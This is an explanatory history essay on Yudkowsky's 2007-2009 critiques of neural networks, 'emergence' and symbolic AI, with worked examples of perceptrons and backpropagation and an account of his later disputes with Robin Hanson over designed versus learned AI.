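# How early rationalist doubts about neural networks turned into the argument that opaque AI is dangerous

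## What did neural networks, symbolic AI and "emergence" mean in 2008?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for more than twenty years that a machine smarter than people could be a mortal danger to them. Between 2006 and 2009 he published several hundred essays on reasoning and science, many of them about artificial intelligence (AI). In these he mocked the enthusiasm for neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. He especially scorned the hope that intelligence would emerge from such a network even if nobody understood it, and he expected general AI to come from systems whose makers knew why they worked. Neural networks succeeded anyway, and he now argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, in large part because nobody fully understands what happens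 inside these networks.

Yudkowsky had no university training. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2009 his posts moved to LessWrong, a new site for the blog's readers. Many of those readers called themselves rationalists, since the posts were mostly about how to reason well. Yudkowsky wrote most of what this community published on AI in those years. Others on the blog, including Hanson, disagreed with him, often in the comments under the posts.

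### Symbolic AI

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained on Overcoming Bias that people who heard he worked in AI kept asking whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if those were the only two kinds of AI.

Expert systems belonged to symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, which dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s. Its builders treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. In the standard toy example, a programmer types in a fact, human(Socrates), and a rule: for any X, if human(X), then mortal(X). The program finds that Socrates meets the rule's condition and adds a new fact, mortal(Socrates). Anyone who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to the two typed lines. But the program has no other information about Socrates or death. The word "human" means something only to the programmer, and the program would run the same way if "blob7"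 replaced it throughout.

Expert systems did this at scale. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that they encoded the knowledge of a particular discipline, such as law or medicine, and that investors had high hopes for them in the early 1980s. Sales then slumped and investors withdrew, a collapse that people in the field call the AI winter.

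Everyday knowledge was harder to write down as rules. Researchers used the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" to show why nobody could write simple rules for parsing English, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM. To find the verb in each, a program would need to store the facts that fruit flies exist and time flies do not, along with a great many others. Efforts to write down all such facts failed. Speech recognition advanced by a different method. From the 1970s, a group at IBM used computers to estimate, from huge collections of text, how likely one word was to follow another. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence.

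This statistical work belonged to neither camp, and neither did Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked propositions with probabilities attached, and the probabilities change by fixed rules as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky cited them as a technique left out of the choice between logic and neural networks. By 2008 the two-way split described the field poorly, though most outsiders saw the field that way.

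### From the perceptron to backpropagation

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units are the best way to build or explain intelligence. Its first famous machine was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds the results, and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total passes a threshold. When it gives a wrong answer during training, a rule changes the weights slightly to move the total toward the correct side of the threshold. Rosenblatt's hardware version, the Mark I, had a 400-pixel camera for input and 512 adjustable weights.

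In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book on what such machines could not do. The best-known case is the function "exclusive or" (XOR), which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, the output is yes when the total is greater than *t*. With neither input on, the total is 0 and the output must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. Each input alone must produce a yes, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. With both inputs on, the output is therefore yes when it should be no, so no choice of weights and threshold can compute XOR.

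A network with an extra layer can compute XOR. It needs two units between the inputs and the output. The "either" unit switches on when at least one input is on, and the "both" unit switches on only when both are. The output is yes when "either" is on and "both" is off. A person can set the weights by hand, but researchers lacked a practical way for a network to find them through training. A weight in the middle affects the output only through other units, so it was unclear which way to adjust it.

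Yudkowsky repeated the usual story that the 1969 result killed research on neural networks for a decade. Haigh gives a milder account in Communications of the ACM, in which connectionism lost its place in most computer science departments and had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, but work on pattern recognition continued elsewhere, much of it in engineering schools.

The solution that caught on was backpropagation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, defined the error of a network as half the squared difference between its output and the desired output, summed over all the examples. They then changed every weight by the same rule:

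new weight = old weight − step size × gradient of the error

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. For example, a single weight of 3 might multiply an input of 2 to give an output of 6, when the right answer is 10. The error, half the square of the difference, is 8. The gradient is the output minus the target, times the input: (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8. The output rises to 7.6 and the error drops to 2.88. A second step brings the weight to 4.28 and the error to about 1.04. Gradient descent repeats these steps, which here move the weight towards 5, where the error is zero.

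Backpropagation calculates the gradients for weights deeper inside the network. Suppose an earlier weight feeds a unit whose output then passes through a later weight. The effect of a small change in the earlier weight is multiplied by the later weight on its way to the output. The earlier weight's gradient is therefore the gradient already calculated nearer the output, multiplied by the factors in between. Each unit also applies a curved function to its total, which adds one more factor. The calculation starts at the output and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule from school calculus. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) noted that several groups had discovered backpropagation independently during the 1970s and 1980s.

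### What neural networks could do around 2008

Neural networks could read handwritten digits very well. Yann LeCun and others at Bell Labs trained networks to do this, and commercial cheque-reading machines used them from 1996. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States.

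The work that revived the field was also tested on digits. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a network with about 1.7 million weights and three hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They trained it one layer at a time, so that each layer learned to model the activity of the one below, and then adjusted the whole network. It misclassified 1.25 per cent of 10,000 test images. Support vector machines, a rival method with a tidier mathematical theory, misclassified 1.4 per cent, or about fifteen more images, and the best ordinary backpropagation networks not tailored to the task misclassified 1.5 per cent.

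The depth of the network mattered more than the score, which alone was no reason to expect a revolution. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, wrote that researchers had wanted for decades to train networks with many layers, but nobody had reported success before 2006 except with convolutional networks, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of an image. Other networks with more than one or two hidden layers had given worse results. By 2009 the new methods had spread to language processing, robotics and other areas, and they had set a record on a small-vocabulary test of speech recognition. But Bengio's answer to whether any algorithm could understand a scene and describe it in words was "Not really, except in very limited settings."

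Most researchers expected less of neural networks than Bengio did. Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI article, took an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008, as a new graduate student in computer science, and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater. One reason for the low expectations was the belief that gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error, could get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error but it is still far above the lowest possible. According to LeCun and colleagues, this worry was common in the late 1990s, when most of the machine-learning community abandoned neural networks. It turned out to be largely mistaken for big networks. Rumelhart and colleagues had already reported in 1986 that their networks very rarely got stuck in bad minima, and that adding a few connections helped when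 they did.

The other reasons were more practical. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton recalled that rival methods in the 1990s were easier for novices to apply and did as well or better on many problems. Data and computing power were also scarce. LeCun's 1998 document reader had only 60,000 weights, and researchers were just beginning to use graphics chips, which made training ten or twenty times faster.

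Yudkowsky, by contrast, complained that people outside the field still saw neural networks as a daring new idea, some thirty years after they were first marketed that way. He and Lee were probably both right about the people they had met. A low opinion of neural networks was common among specialists in 2008.

### Emergence

Philosophers and scientists call a property emergent when a whole has it but its individual parts do not, such as the temperature or pressure of a gas made up of molecules. In AI the word was associated with the bottom-up approach, which starts with simple elements, perhaps crude models of brain cells, and looks for ways of connecting them that produce something larger. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, contrasted this with the top-down approach of symbolic AI, which starts with a task such as playing a game and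 breaks it into smaller steps until a programmer can write each one.

Hopes for emergence extended beyond neural networks. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray filled a simulated computer with small programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time. He reported that they followed the same evolutionary patterns as living populations, only faster. Some researchers saw this kind of artificial life as a third approach to AI, alongside symbolic AI and connectionism.

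Rumelhart and colleagues gave a small example of the connectionist version. They trained a network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each fact had three parts, such as a person, the relation "aunt", and that person's aunt. The input had a separate unit for every person, with nothing to mark nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the other four right. One hidden unit had come to encode whether a person was English or Italian, another the person's generation, and another the branch of the family.

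Nobody had programmed those categories, so it is fair to say that they emerged. But calling them emergent doesn't explain why the network learned them. It learned them because sorting people by generation and branch reduces the error. The two trees also match, so whatever the network learns about one family helps with the other. The early essays attacked the use of "emergence" in place of this kind of explanation.

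### Three ways to understand an AI

People who say that nobody understands neural networks can mean quite different things, and a good deal of later argument turns on which.

They might mean the training procedure, and in that sense researchers understood neural networks well in 2008. The one-weight example above contains most of the idea, and Yudkowsky called backpropagation "ridiculously simple". Someone who knows the procedure can build or rebuild a network without knowing why it mistook a particular 4 for a 9.

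That requires knowing what the trained weights compute, which people could work out for small networks. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, and explained its solution in a figure caption. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero and left the unit off. The three weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could cancel. When both hidden units were off, the output came on. Yudkowsky described a running robot, modelled closely on biology, whose network had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and said that its builders certainly knew how it worked.

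Nobody could write a caption like that for 1.7 million weights. Hinton and colleagues could make their digit network generate images, which they described as looking into its mind. The images showed what kind of shape the network had learned to treat as a 2, but not which weights did what. Large statistical language systems had the same problem. As Haigh noted in Communications of the ACM, no documented link connects their weights to particular pieces of knowledge. Pearl, by contrast, wanted models that could support a conclusion with a chain of meaningful steps.

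The most demanding sense is a general theory of intelligence that explains why some processes produce intelligent behaviour and others do not, well enough to predict whether a design will work before anyone builds it. Nobody had such a theory in 2008, and there may not be one. Minsky thought it was a mistake to want to explain thinking through a few principles, as physics explains matter, because the brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

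A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A reader could check every rule in an expert system and be no closer to a theory of intelligence, and someone who had such a theory might still be unable to tell what a particular network had learned from its training data. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a neural network was, if anything, "more analyzable" than the Socrates program, because more of the real work happened on a chip he could inspect and less in the head of whoever typed the symbols. He was describing a kind of network that usually had three layers.

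## What did the early essays argue against neural networks and emergence?

In a series of essays between August 2007 and December 2008, Yudkowsky attacked the reasons people gave for expecting neural networks to become intelligent, though he did not object to the networks' mathematics. He reminded readers more than once that a conclusion can be true even when the reasons given for it are bad. But he also hinted, and a few times said outright, that neural networks would not become intelligent. Most of his arguments are sound, but they give little support to these predictions.

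### The word "emergence"

In "The Futility of Emergence" (August 2007), Yudkowsky compared emergence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, and to vitalism, the belief that a special force animates living matter. Both had felt like explanations but had not helped anyone predict anything. He wrote that he had lost track of how many people had told him that intelligence was an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it.

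He started from a common definition of emergent behaviour as whatever arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Taken literally, this covers everything in the universe above the level of a single quark. He suggested deleting the word from a sentence to see what is lost. For example, "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which tells the reader just as much. Replacing "emergent" with "magical" also leaves the predictions unchanged.

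Probability theory makes the point exact. After an observation, a person should change the odds on a hypothesis like this:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that intelligence emerges from complexity, and we observe that a very complex network cannot hold a conversation. If the hypothesis and its denial both make failure as likely as success, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds. Success wouldn't change them either, so no experiment on any network could count for or against the hypothesis.

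Yudkowsky objected only to this use of the word. He did not mind people saying that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because physicists have a detailed model of those interactions, one that could turn out to be wrong.

Many readers defended the word "emergence" in the comments. One offered superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, and ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism found in iron, as perfect examples. Yudkowsky answered: "Yes. So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. That's the problem." Another reader objected that the parts of a non-superconducting lump are also non-superconducting, so nothing new appears in the whole. A third said "non-superconductivity" is ambiguous. It could mean ordinary conduction, which emerges because it does not exist at the level of quantum fields, or just the absence of superconductivity, which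 does not emerge.

Yudkowsky's reply fails either way. If he meant ordinary conduction, then that and superconductivity are both emergent, which is no more of a problem than cats and dogs both being mammals. If he meant the absence of superconductivity, then the word "emergent" does exclude something.

Other readers thought the word "emergent" excluded more. One contrasted two theories of market crashes. In the first, a crash happens when certain conditions line up, such as rising interest rates, a slowing economy and investors who have borrowed too much. In the second, ordinary investor behaviour produces booms and crashes from time to time, without a special rule for either. People would call crashes emergent only under the second theory. Similarly, people once thought the queen controlled a bee colony, and now know that its activity comes from many bees acting separately. Calling something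 emergent in this sense gives a listener at least a little information, namely that nobody is in charge of it.

Yudkowsky found it suspicious that so many people thought the word "emergence" useful yet defined it differently. People who defended the word replied that "cause", "bias" and "intelligence" also have disputed definitions. Several doubted that anyone used emergence as an explanation, since he named nobody in the essay who did. Eighteen years later, a LessWrong reader searched the web for "the power of emergence" and found an interview with Steven Johnson, who had written a popular book on the subject. Johnson called emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems". He then talked about ants following simple rules, so he probably meant "magical" loosely, but his remark is close to the habit Yudkowsky described.

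The reader was responding to *Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 essay that tried to define emergence in a way that avoided Yudkowsky's criticism. It calls a system emergent if it is "more closely aligned with a macroscopic phenomenon than with its component parts". For example, more than twenty varieties of eye have evolved out of different cells, and it makes sense to call them all eyes because they all form a picture of the surroundings. Similarly, a slime mould's feeding network and the Tokyo railway system have similar shapes because both efficiently connect places on the same sort of map. *Emergence Spirals* treats this convergence as the sign of emergence, and rejects the more familiar test of whether anyone can reduce the system to its parts.

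The new definition does exclude some things. Its author said it excludes heat, for example. But the reader with the search results objected that inventing a better concept and giving it the old name doesn't answer the criticism of the old usage. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent in the new sense learns that different materials might produce it, but not how to build it or whether a particular network will have it.

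Another LessWrong reader explained why this mattered for AI. "Consciousness emerges from neurons" might mean that at least one arrangement of a hundred billion neurons is conscious, which human brains show to be true. Or it might mean that most arrangements are, so that anyone who simulates enough randomly connected neurons will get consciousness. Someone who hopes to get consciousness or intelligence by wiring up a great many units and waiting needs the second claim, but has evidence only for the first. Yudkowsky's essay is a good argument against that plan, but not against training the network, because training searches for the rare arrangements that work.

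### A thirty-year-old novelty

Later in 2007 Yudkowsky wrote "The Outside the Box Box", about people who try to be original and all end up with the same idea. He complained that in AI this idea was neural networks, and he called the outsiders who still thought them revolutionary "aging hippies". He said venture capitalists had the same weakness and mostly chased whatever innovation had made money six months before. One investor, Steve Jurvetson, told him that his firm would fund a start-up if two partners liked it, but not if all of them did.

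Yudkowsky concluded that people should try to build the best mousetrap, not an original one. Originality depends on what other people have done, which has no bearing on whether a design works. This is right, but it also means that an idea's age doesn't count against it. He conceded in 2008 that "not every old idea is bad".

The essay's only forecast is a jibe that the idea had been around for thirty years and "Still no general intelligence." One reader replied that the lack of human-level AI did not condemn neural networks, which people were using successfully in many fields. Yudkowsky seems to have come to a similar view, writing a year later that thirty years without real AI didn't justify "any conclusions in particular" about neural networks. That was the better view, because the networks of those years had little data and slow computers, and their failure was weak evidence about what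 larger ones would do.

### Resembling a brain

The best-known argument for neural networks was that brains are networks too. Yudkowsky attacked it in "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" (June 2008) and again in "Failure By Analogy" that November. He wrote that the units in these programs resembled real neurons "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot". Earthworms also have neurons, so having neurons is not enough to make something intelligent.

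He broke the faulty reasoning into steps. Someone wants a certain property, in this case intelligence, which the human brain has. They build a machine that shares one or two features with the brain, such as being massively parallel and densely connected, and conclude that it will be intelligent too. Nothing about the machine itself leads to that conclusion. A medieval alchemist who puts lemon glazing on lead because lemon glazing and gold are both yellow makes the same mistake. So did the inventors who gave their flying machines flapping wings.

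Yudkowsky's favorite example of good engineering was a computer chip that adds. Its beads of solder look a little like the beads on an abacus, but the chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. It works because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would add correctly. If the chip gives 2 + 2 = 5, the designer can look for the faulty step, but if a network built to resemble a brain turns out not to be intelligent, there may be no such step to find, because the mistake was to expect intelligence from the resemblance.

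He also applied this to estimates of computing power. A common proposal was to count the signals passing between neurons each second, buy a computer that could do as many operations, and expect intelligence to follow. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could justify the figure, say 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, to a person who had never heard of a brain. Nobody could, because the brain was the only evidence for it.

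Hanson thought that the line between surface and deep similarities was less clear than Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may look like a causal one to somebody with the right abstractions. Another reader pointed out that a precise enough simulation of a bird will fly in simulated air, even if the programmer knows nothing about aerodynamics. Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with nearly identical insides will behave alike. The summary on the LessWrong wiki, which MinibearRex (2012) reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, makes an exception for things that are especially similar "on a deep level".

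The disagreement was about which features of the brain make it intelligent, and in 2008 nobody knew. Yudkowsky suggested that the neurons might have nothing to do with it. Perhaps brains perform well because of the enormous amount of selection that shaped them, and evolution used neurons because it had nothing better. This conjecture helps his case less than it might seem to. If a long process of optimisation is what matters, then a network trained at length by gradient descent may be like the brain in the relevant respect.

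In "Surface Analogies" Yudkowsky also imagined a proud builder announcing that intelligence would now emerge from his network, and then wrote, "And nothing happens. Why should it?" Years later, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* cited one of Yudkowsky's early statements to explain why he did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, adding that the statement was more precisely a dismissal of the analogy with the brain. A reader replied that this still misrepresented the 2008 argument. The reader has a point about the argument, since a person can reject the analogy and still expect the networks to work for some other reason. But "nothing happens" is a claim about what networks do, and it is hard to imagine Yudkowsky writing it if he had expected them to succeed.

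### The failure of symbolic AI

Connectionists in the 1980s also argued that logical systems had failed to produce real intelligence, so it was time to try networks. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (November 2008), Yudkowsky named this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy. He wrote that the argument looks plausible only if there are just two kinds of AI to choose from. Nobody would accept the failure of technique number 283 as a reason to adopt technique number 420. If a computer with an Intel processor and a fan stops working when someone pulls out its power cord, it doesn't follow that a good computer would have neither part.

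The more approaches to AI there are, the less the failure of one should raise a researcher's confidence in any other. Suppose that exactly one approach will work, and that a researcher starts out thinking them all equally likely. If there are two approaches, the failure of one raises the probability that the other will work from 50 per cent to 100 per cent. If there are a hundred, it raises the probability for each of the others from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent.

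Yudkowsky blamed marketing for the idea that there were only two kinds of AI. In a companion essay, *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), he laid out the sales pitch as a list of opposites. Symbolic AI was top-down, centralised, rigid and serial, while the new AI was bottom-up, distributed, flexible and parallel. People who liked democracy or free markets were supposed to like neural networks for the same reasons, and that good feeling made it easier to believe that the networks would one day think. He was surely right that such feelings are a bad way to predict what a program will do.

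One reader, who remembered the connectionist books of the 1980s, thought he was being unfair about the marketing. The reader wrote that for many people "neural networks" had stood for continuous mathematics in general, at a time when AI researchers did not learn it, use it or want to see it in their papers. The split between the two cultures had been real, even if it left out a lot.

Yudkowsky also overstated his case. He believed that symbolic AI would never produce a general intelligence, even on a computer as big as the Moon, but said that he based this on his own view of intelligence. He wrote that a thousand failed systems written in Prolog, a programming language built on logic, were not even suggestive evidence, since one could equally blame the silicon they all ran on.

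A thousand failures are surely some evidence, though, and whether they count against logic or the silicon hardware depends on why the systems failed. In language, as Haigh's history describes, they failed because programmers could not write down all the facts a program would need. Better chips would not have fixed that, but a program that learned from examples might get round it. So the failure of symbolic AI was some reason to favour learning methods, but not to favour neural networks over other learning methods, such as IBM's statistical approach to speech. To that extent Yudkowsky was right.

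Yudkowsky never made a claim about neural networks as strong as the one about the moon-sized computer. The nearest he came under this essay was in a reply to someone posting as Marvin Minsky. The commenter complained that networks could not learn to tell whether a picture showed one connected object or several unless the number of layers grew with the number of points in the picture, and accused connectionists of keeping quiet about such failures. Yudkowsky replied that if this was true it did not surprise him much, since most neural networks detected local features and connectedness is a property of the whole image. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." That is a statement of taste, but a researcher's taste in which methods deserve attention usually reflects a guess about what will work.

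### Five routes to AI without understanding

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (7 December 2008) begins with a conversation he once had with a man outside the field, who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody had any idea how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance was "a fact about your state of mind" and so could not be what made the networks work. If a network recognises faces, something in its weights enables it to, whether or not anybody knows what.

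This is true, and most people would accept it on reflection. But the man had a second point, that intelligence was too difficult to understand and people would have to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky's remark about ignorance does not answer that. His reply was partly a warning about safety and partly an attack on the hope itself, which he found in five common proposals for building AI:

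1. Work out how many operations the human brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that can match it, and run the best available neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the internet to become so huge and complex that intelligence emerges from it. (Half of his interviewers asked about this one.)
3. Program a very large number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about how they are related.
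4. Scan a human brain in fine detail and build a duplicate, part by part.
5. Use an enormous amount of computing power to evolve an AI, since natural selection is known to have produced intelligence once.

He argued that each of them allowed people to believe they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He added that the belief was "not necessarily false". Copying a brain and evolving an AI "will eventually work", given enough time and resources, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

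Copying the brain and repeating natural selection both repeat something that has already succeeded. The brain is intelligent, so a good enough copy should be too, and natural selection did produce the brain. Building a supercomputer as fast as the brain copies only its speed. Neural networks appear in the list only as the software for that supercomputer, and Yudkowsky did not say whether they would work.

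Yudkowsky had granted that evolution would produce intelligence, so he needed a reason to think that training a neural network would not. Evolution tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without anyone having to understand the result. Gradient descent doesn't require that understanding either, and it searches much more efficiently because it calculates which way to move each weight. He knew this, and in the essay on connectionism he had described random changes as doing things "the truly stupid way". Possible reasons for treating the two differently include that natural selection tested whole animals in a complicated world for hundreds of millions of years, while the networks of 2008 learned to read digits. But researchers could change the scale and the tasks, and he didn't discuss this difference.

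His clearest forecast is in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, published a few weeks earlier: "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't." He added caveats, including that nobody can be sure a search will succeed before running it. Even so, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the admission that evolving an AI would work, since the people running the simulation would not know which of their creatures would become intelligent.

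It also goes against his own advice earlier in that essay that people who can only be right six times out of ten should say 60 per cent, not 90. By that standard, someone who doesn't know whether a design will work should give it some probability of working, perhaps a small one. Saying "It won't" claims much more knowledge than that. It's reasonable as a rule of thumb for one designer with one design, since most designs that nobody has a reason to believe in will fail. But a whole research field can try thousands of designs and keep the few that work.

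When LessWrong reran its old posts some years later, a reader made the same complaint more bluntly in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*: "You can build things you don't understand." The reader wrote that machine learning did this routinely, with results that outperformed other methods. Yudkowsky was entitled to his preferences about how to do research, the reader argued, but he was stating them as certainties.

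Yudkowsky and the reader disagreed partly because they meant different things by understanding. The reader was talking about algorithms that work although nobody can follow them. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of intelligence that somebody could explain step by step without pointing to humans as an example. He thought symbolic AI had lacked such a theory too, and that the connectionists never criticised their rivals for this because they had the same problem. Both groups reminded him of alchemists, who memorised recipes and complained about how hard it was to make gold. He wrote that things "got much easier to do" once scientists worked out what matter was made of.

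Hanson doubted that the same would happen with intelligence. "Some systems can just be a mass of details," he replied under the post, and the only way to master such a system is to master the details. He thought anyone relying on future insights should ask how many they would need and how often such insights come along, and he did not find AI's record encouraging. If he was right, someone who refused to build anything without a theory might wait forever, while someone with a method for learning the details from data could start building.

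Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights into intelligence exist, and then, separately, whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. The next day he wrote that he had worn himself out on his daily walk trying to establish why he believed what he did about how much of AI "compresses to large insights" and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty".

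## What kind of AI did these writers expect instead, and who disagreed at the time?

By 2008, Yudkowsky had rejected both symbolic AI and neural networks for at least ten years. But he mocked neural networks so often that some people came to remember him as a supporter of symbolic AI. One LessWrong reader, unsure of the memory, recalled a Facebook discussion some time between 2014 and 2017 in which he seemed to favor it. His early essays don't support that impression. His remark about symbolic AI and the moon-sized computer was harsher than anything he wrote about neural networks.

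He expected designed AI, a system whose makers could explain step by step why it behaved intelligently. In 1998 he thought people would write its thinking by hand, but by 2008 he thought a small, well-understood core could learn most of the rest.

### Thought written by hand

In September 1998, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky replied to a man on a mailing list who expected memory, imagination and intuition to emerge from artificial neural networks. In his reply, *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he called both schools "flat wrong". He wrote that thought would not appear by magic out of symbols or a network, but "has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK."

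The man had asked how anybody could program analogy. Yudkowsky pointed to Copycat, a program from Douglas Hofstadter's research group that solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" Copycat breaks down the job of seeing an analogy into smaller ones, such as finding bonds between neighbouring letters and grouping letters. Yudkowsky wanted to break down the rest of thinking in the same way. His AI would also use strictly logical programs, but only the way a person uses a pocket calculator.

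### Five levels

Yudkowsky (2002) developed the idea in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper for a collection on general AI. He compared the mind to a body, whose organs depend on one another, so that a person without a heart dies rather than becoming slightly less efficient. He blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple process behind all of intelligence. He argued that researchers had tried logic, then parallelism, then fuzziness, each time ignoring everything else about the mind.

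The paper divides a mind into five levels, each built out of the one before:

1. Code, the instructions that the computer runs.
2. Sensory modalities, such as vision, which detect features in what comes in and can also run in reverse to produce mental images.
3. Concepts, which the mind abstracts from sensory experience.
4. Thoughts, which combine concepts.
5. Deliberation, the run of thoughts that a person hears as an inner voice while working on a problem.

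Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and he tried to work out what his mind must have done in the second or so this took. It had picked out the triangle's shape and ignored its colour. It had turned the triangle into a pyramid, because a flat triangle doesn't fit a solid bulb. Then it had smoothed the pyramid's edges, because sharp glass cuts people. He offered this as an illustration rather than evidence, since people are bad at observing their own minds.

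A symbolic program that stores "light bulb" as a word with links to other words can do none of this, because it has no image to alter. Yudkowsky thought storing concepts this way was the most damaging mistake in AI. He compared it to teaching a computer to add by typing in every sum. For 32-bit numbers, the list would need about eighteen billion billion entries, while a chip can add them using a few rules for combining individual bits.

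He thought his AI could start out unfinished. Evolution can add a part only if it is useful straight away, but an engineer can install several that are useless until they work together. So the first version might be a "complete but imbecilic mind", which could then help its makers finish the work.

The paper is more convincing about what symbolic AI left out than about whether these five levels are the right replacement. Yudkowsky described a design but had no working program to show that its parts would do what he hoped. His remarks on neural networks are also milder than those in his later essays. He called them "generically intelligent", though not generally intelligent, because people could train them on any problem where small improvements lead to a solution and the computer is fast enough to follow them. Faster computers make that condition easier to meet, so his argument allowed for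 more progress from neural networks than he seems to have noticed.

### Learning that somebody understands

By 2008 Yudkowsky had much more to say about probability. He liked Pearl's Bayesian networks, because people can either program them by hand or let them learn from data, and can prove from the axioms of probability that the method is correct. Some versions only estimate the answer by random sampling, and here the proof is that the estimate would become exact if the program ran for long enough. (He admitted that nobody runs it for that long.)

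The neural network Yudkowsky praised that year, which used about twenty neurons to control a running robot, also learned. The robot could already walk, and it taught itself to run in about a minute, with a support to keep it from toppling. He clearly had no objection to neurons or to learning when the builders could explain what each neuron did.

At a conference in November 2008, somebody told Yudkowsky that Google's translation program was a victory for the other kind of AI, since the team had built an Arabic translator from a huge collection of text though none of them spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky replied that this mattered no more than the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, being poor chess players. He guessed that the Google team had used well-understood Bayesian methods. Peter Norvig of Google, who was also at the conference, told him that they had started with a real Bayesian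 calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it.

Yudkowsky wanted the makers of an AI to know why its way of learning should lead to true beliefs, even if they didn't know everything it knew. Bayes' rule gives a reason, because it specifies how far each piece of evidence should move a belief. With gradient descent, they can expect only that the error on the training examples will tend to fall. But Norvig's team gave up the strict guarantee of Bayes' rule when they moved away from the exact calculation, and their translator still worked.

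### Raw data or shared content

Hanson disagreed with this view. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world before anyone else caught up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different designs would have little to sell one another. If two of them each saw an apple for the first time, they would in effect store what they learned in different languages, and a new AI would find it easier to learn about apples from examples than to import another's ideas.

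Hanson answered on 6 December that this was true of academic researchers, who would rather write papers than share parts, but that commercial software developers tried much harder to follow common standards. He admired Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by typing in a huge number of facts in a shared format. He wrote that creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into "the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". He argued that nobody could build a cell or a developed economy that way either, because both need a lot of good content as well as a good structure.

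Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby counted as raw data going into the right architecture, though he said the analogy was generally terrible. Hanson replied that a baby is also born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky said this was much like the AI he had in mind, except that the AI would start with much less. Its makers would mostly give it priors, assumptions about how likely various explanations are before any evidence. They would also have to build in Bayes' rule, causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to their effects) and *modus ponens*, the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

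By this point they disagreed mainly about how much prior information an AI would need. Hanson accepted that good priors were essential, and explained that by "info" he meant anything that helps a mind pay attention to the right things, rather than facts like the capital of France. He did not object to building in Bayes' rule, but thought that it would not get the AI very far, and that the AI would also have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

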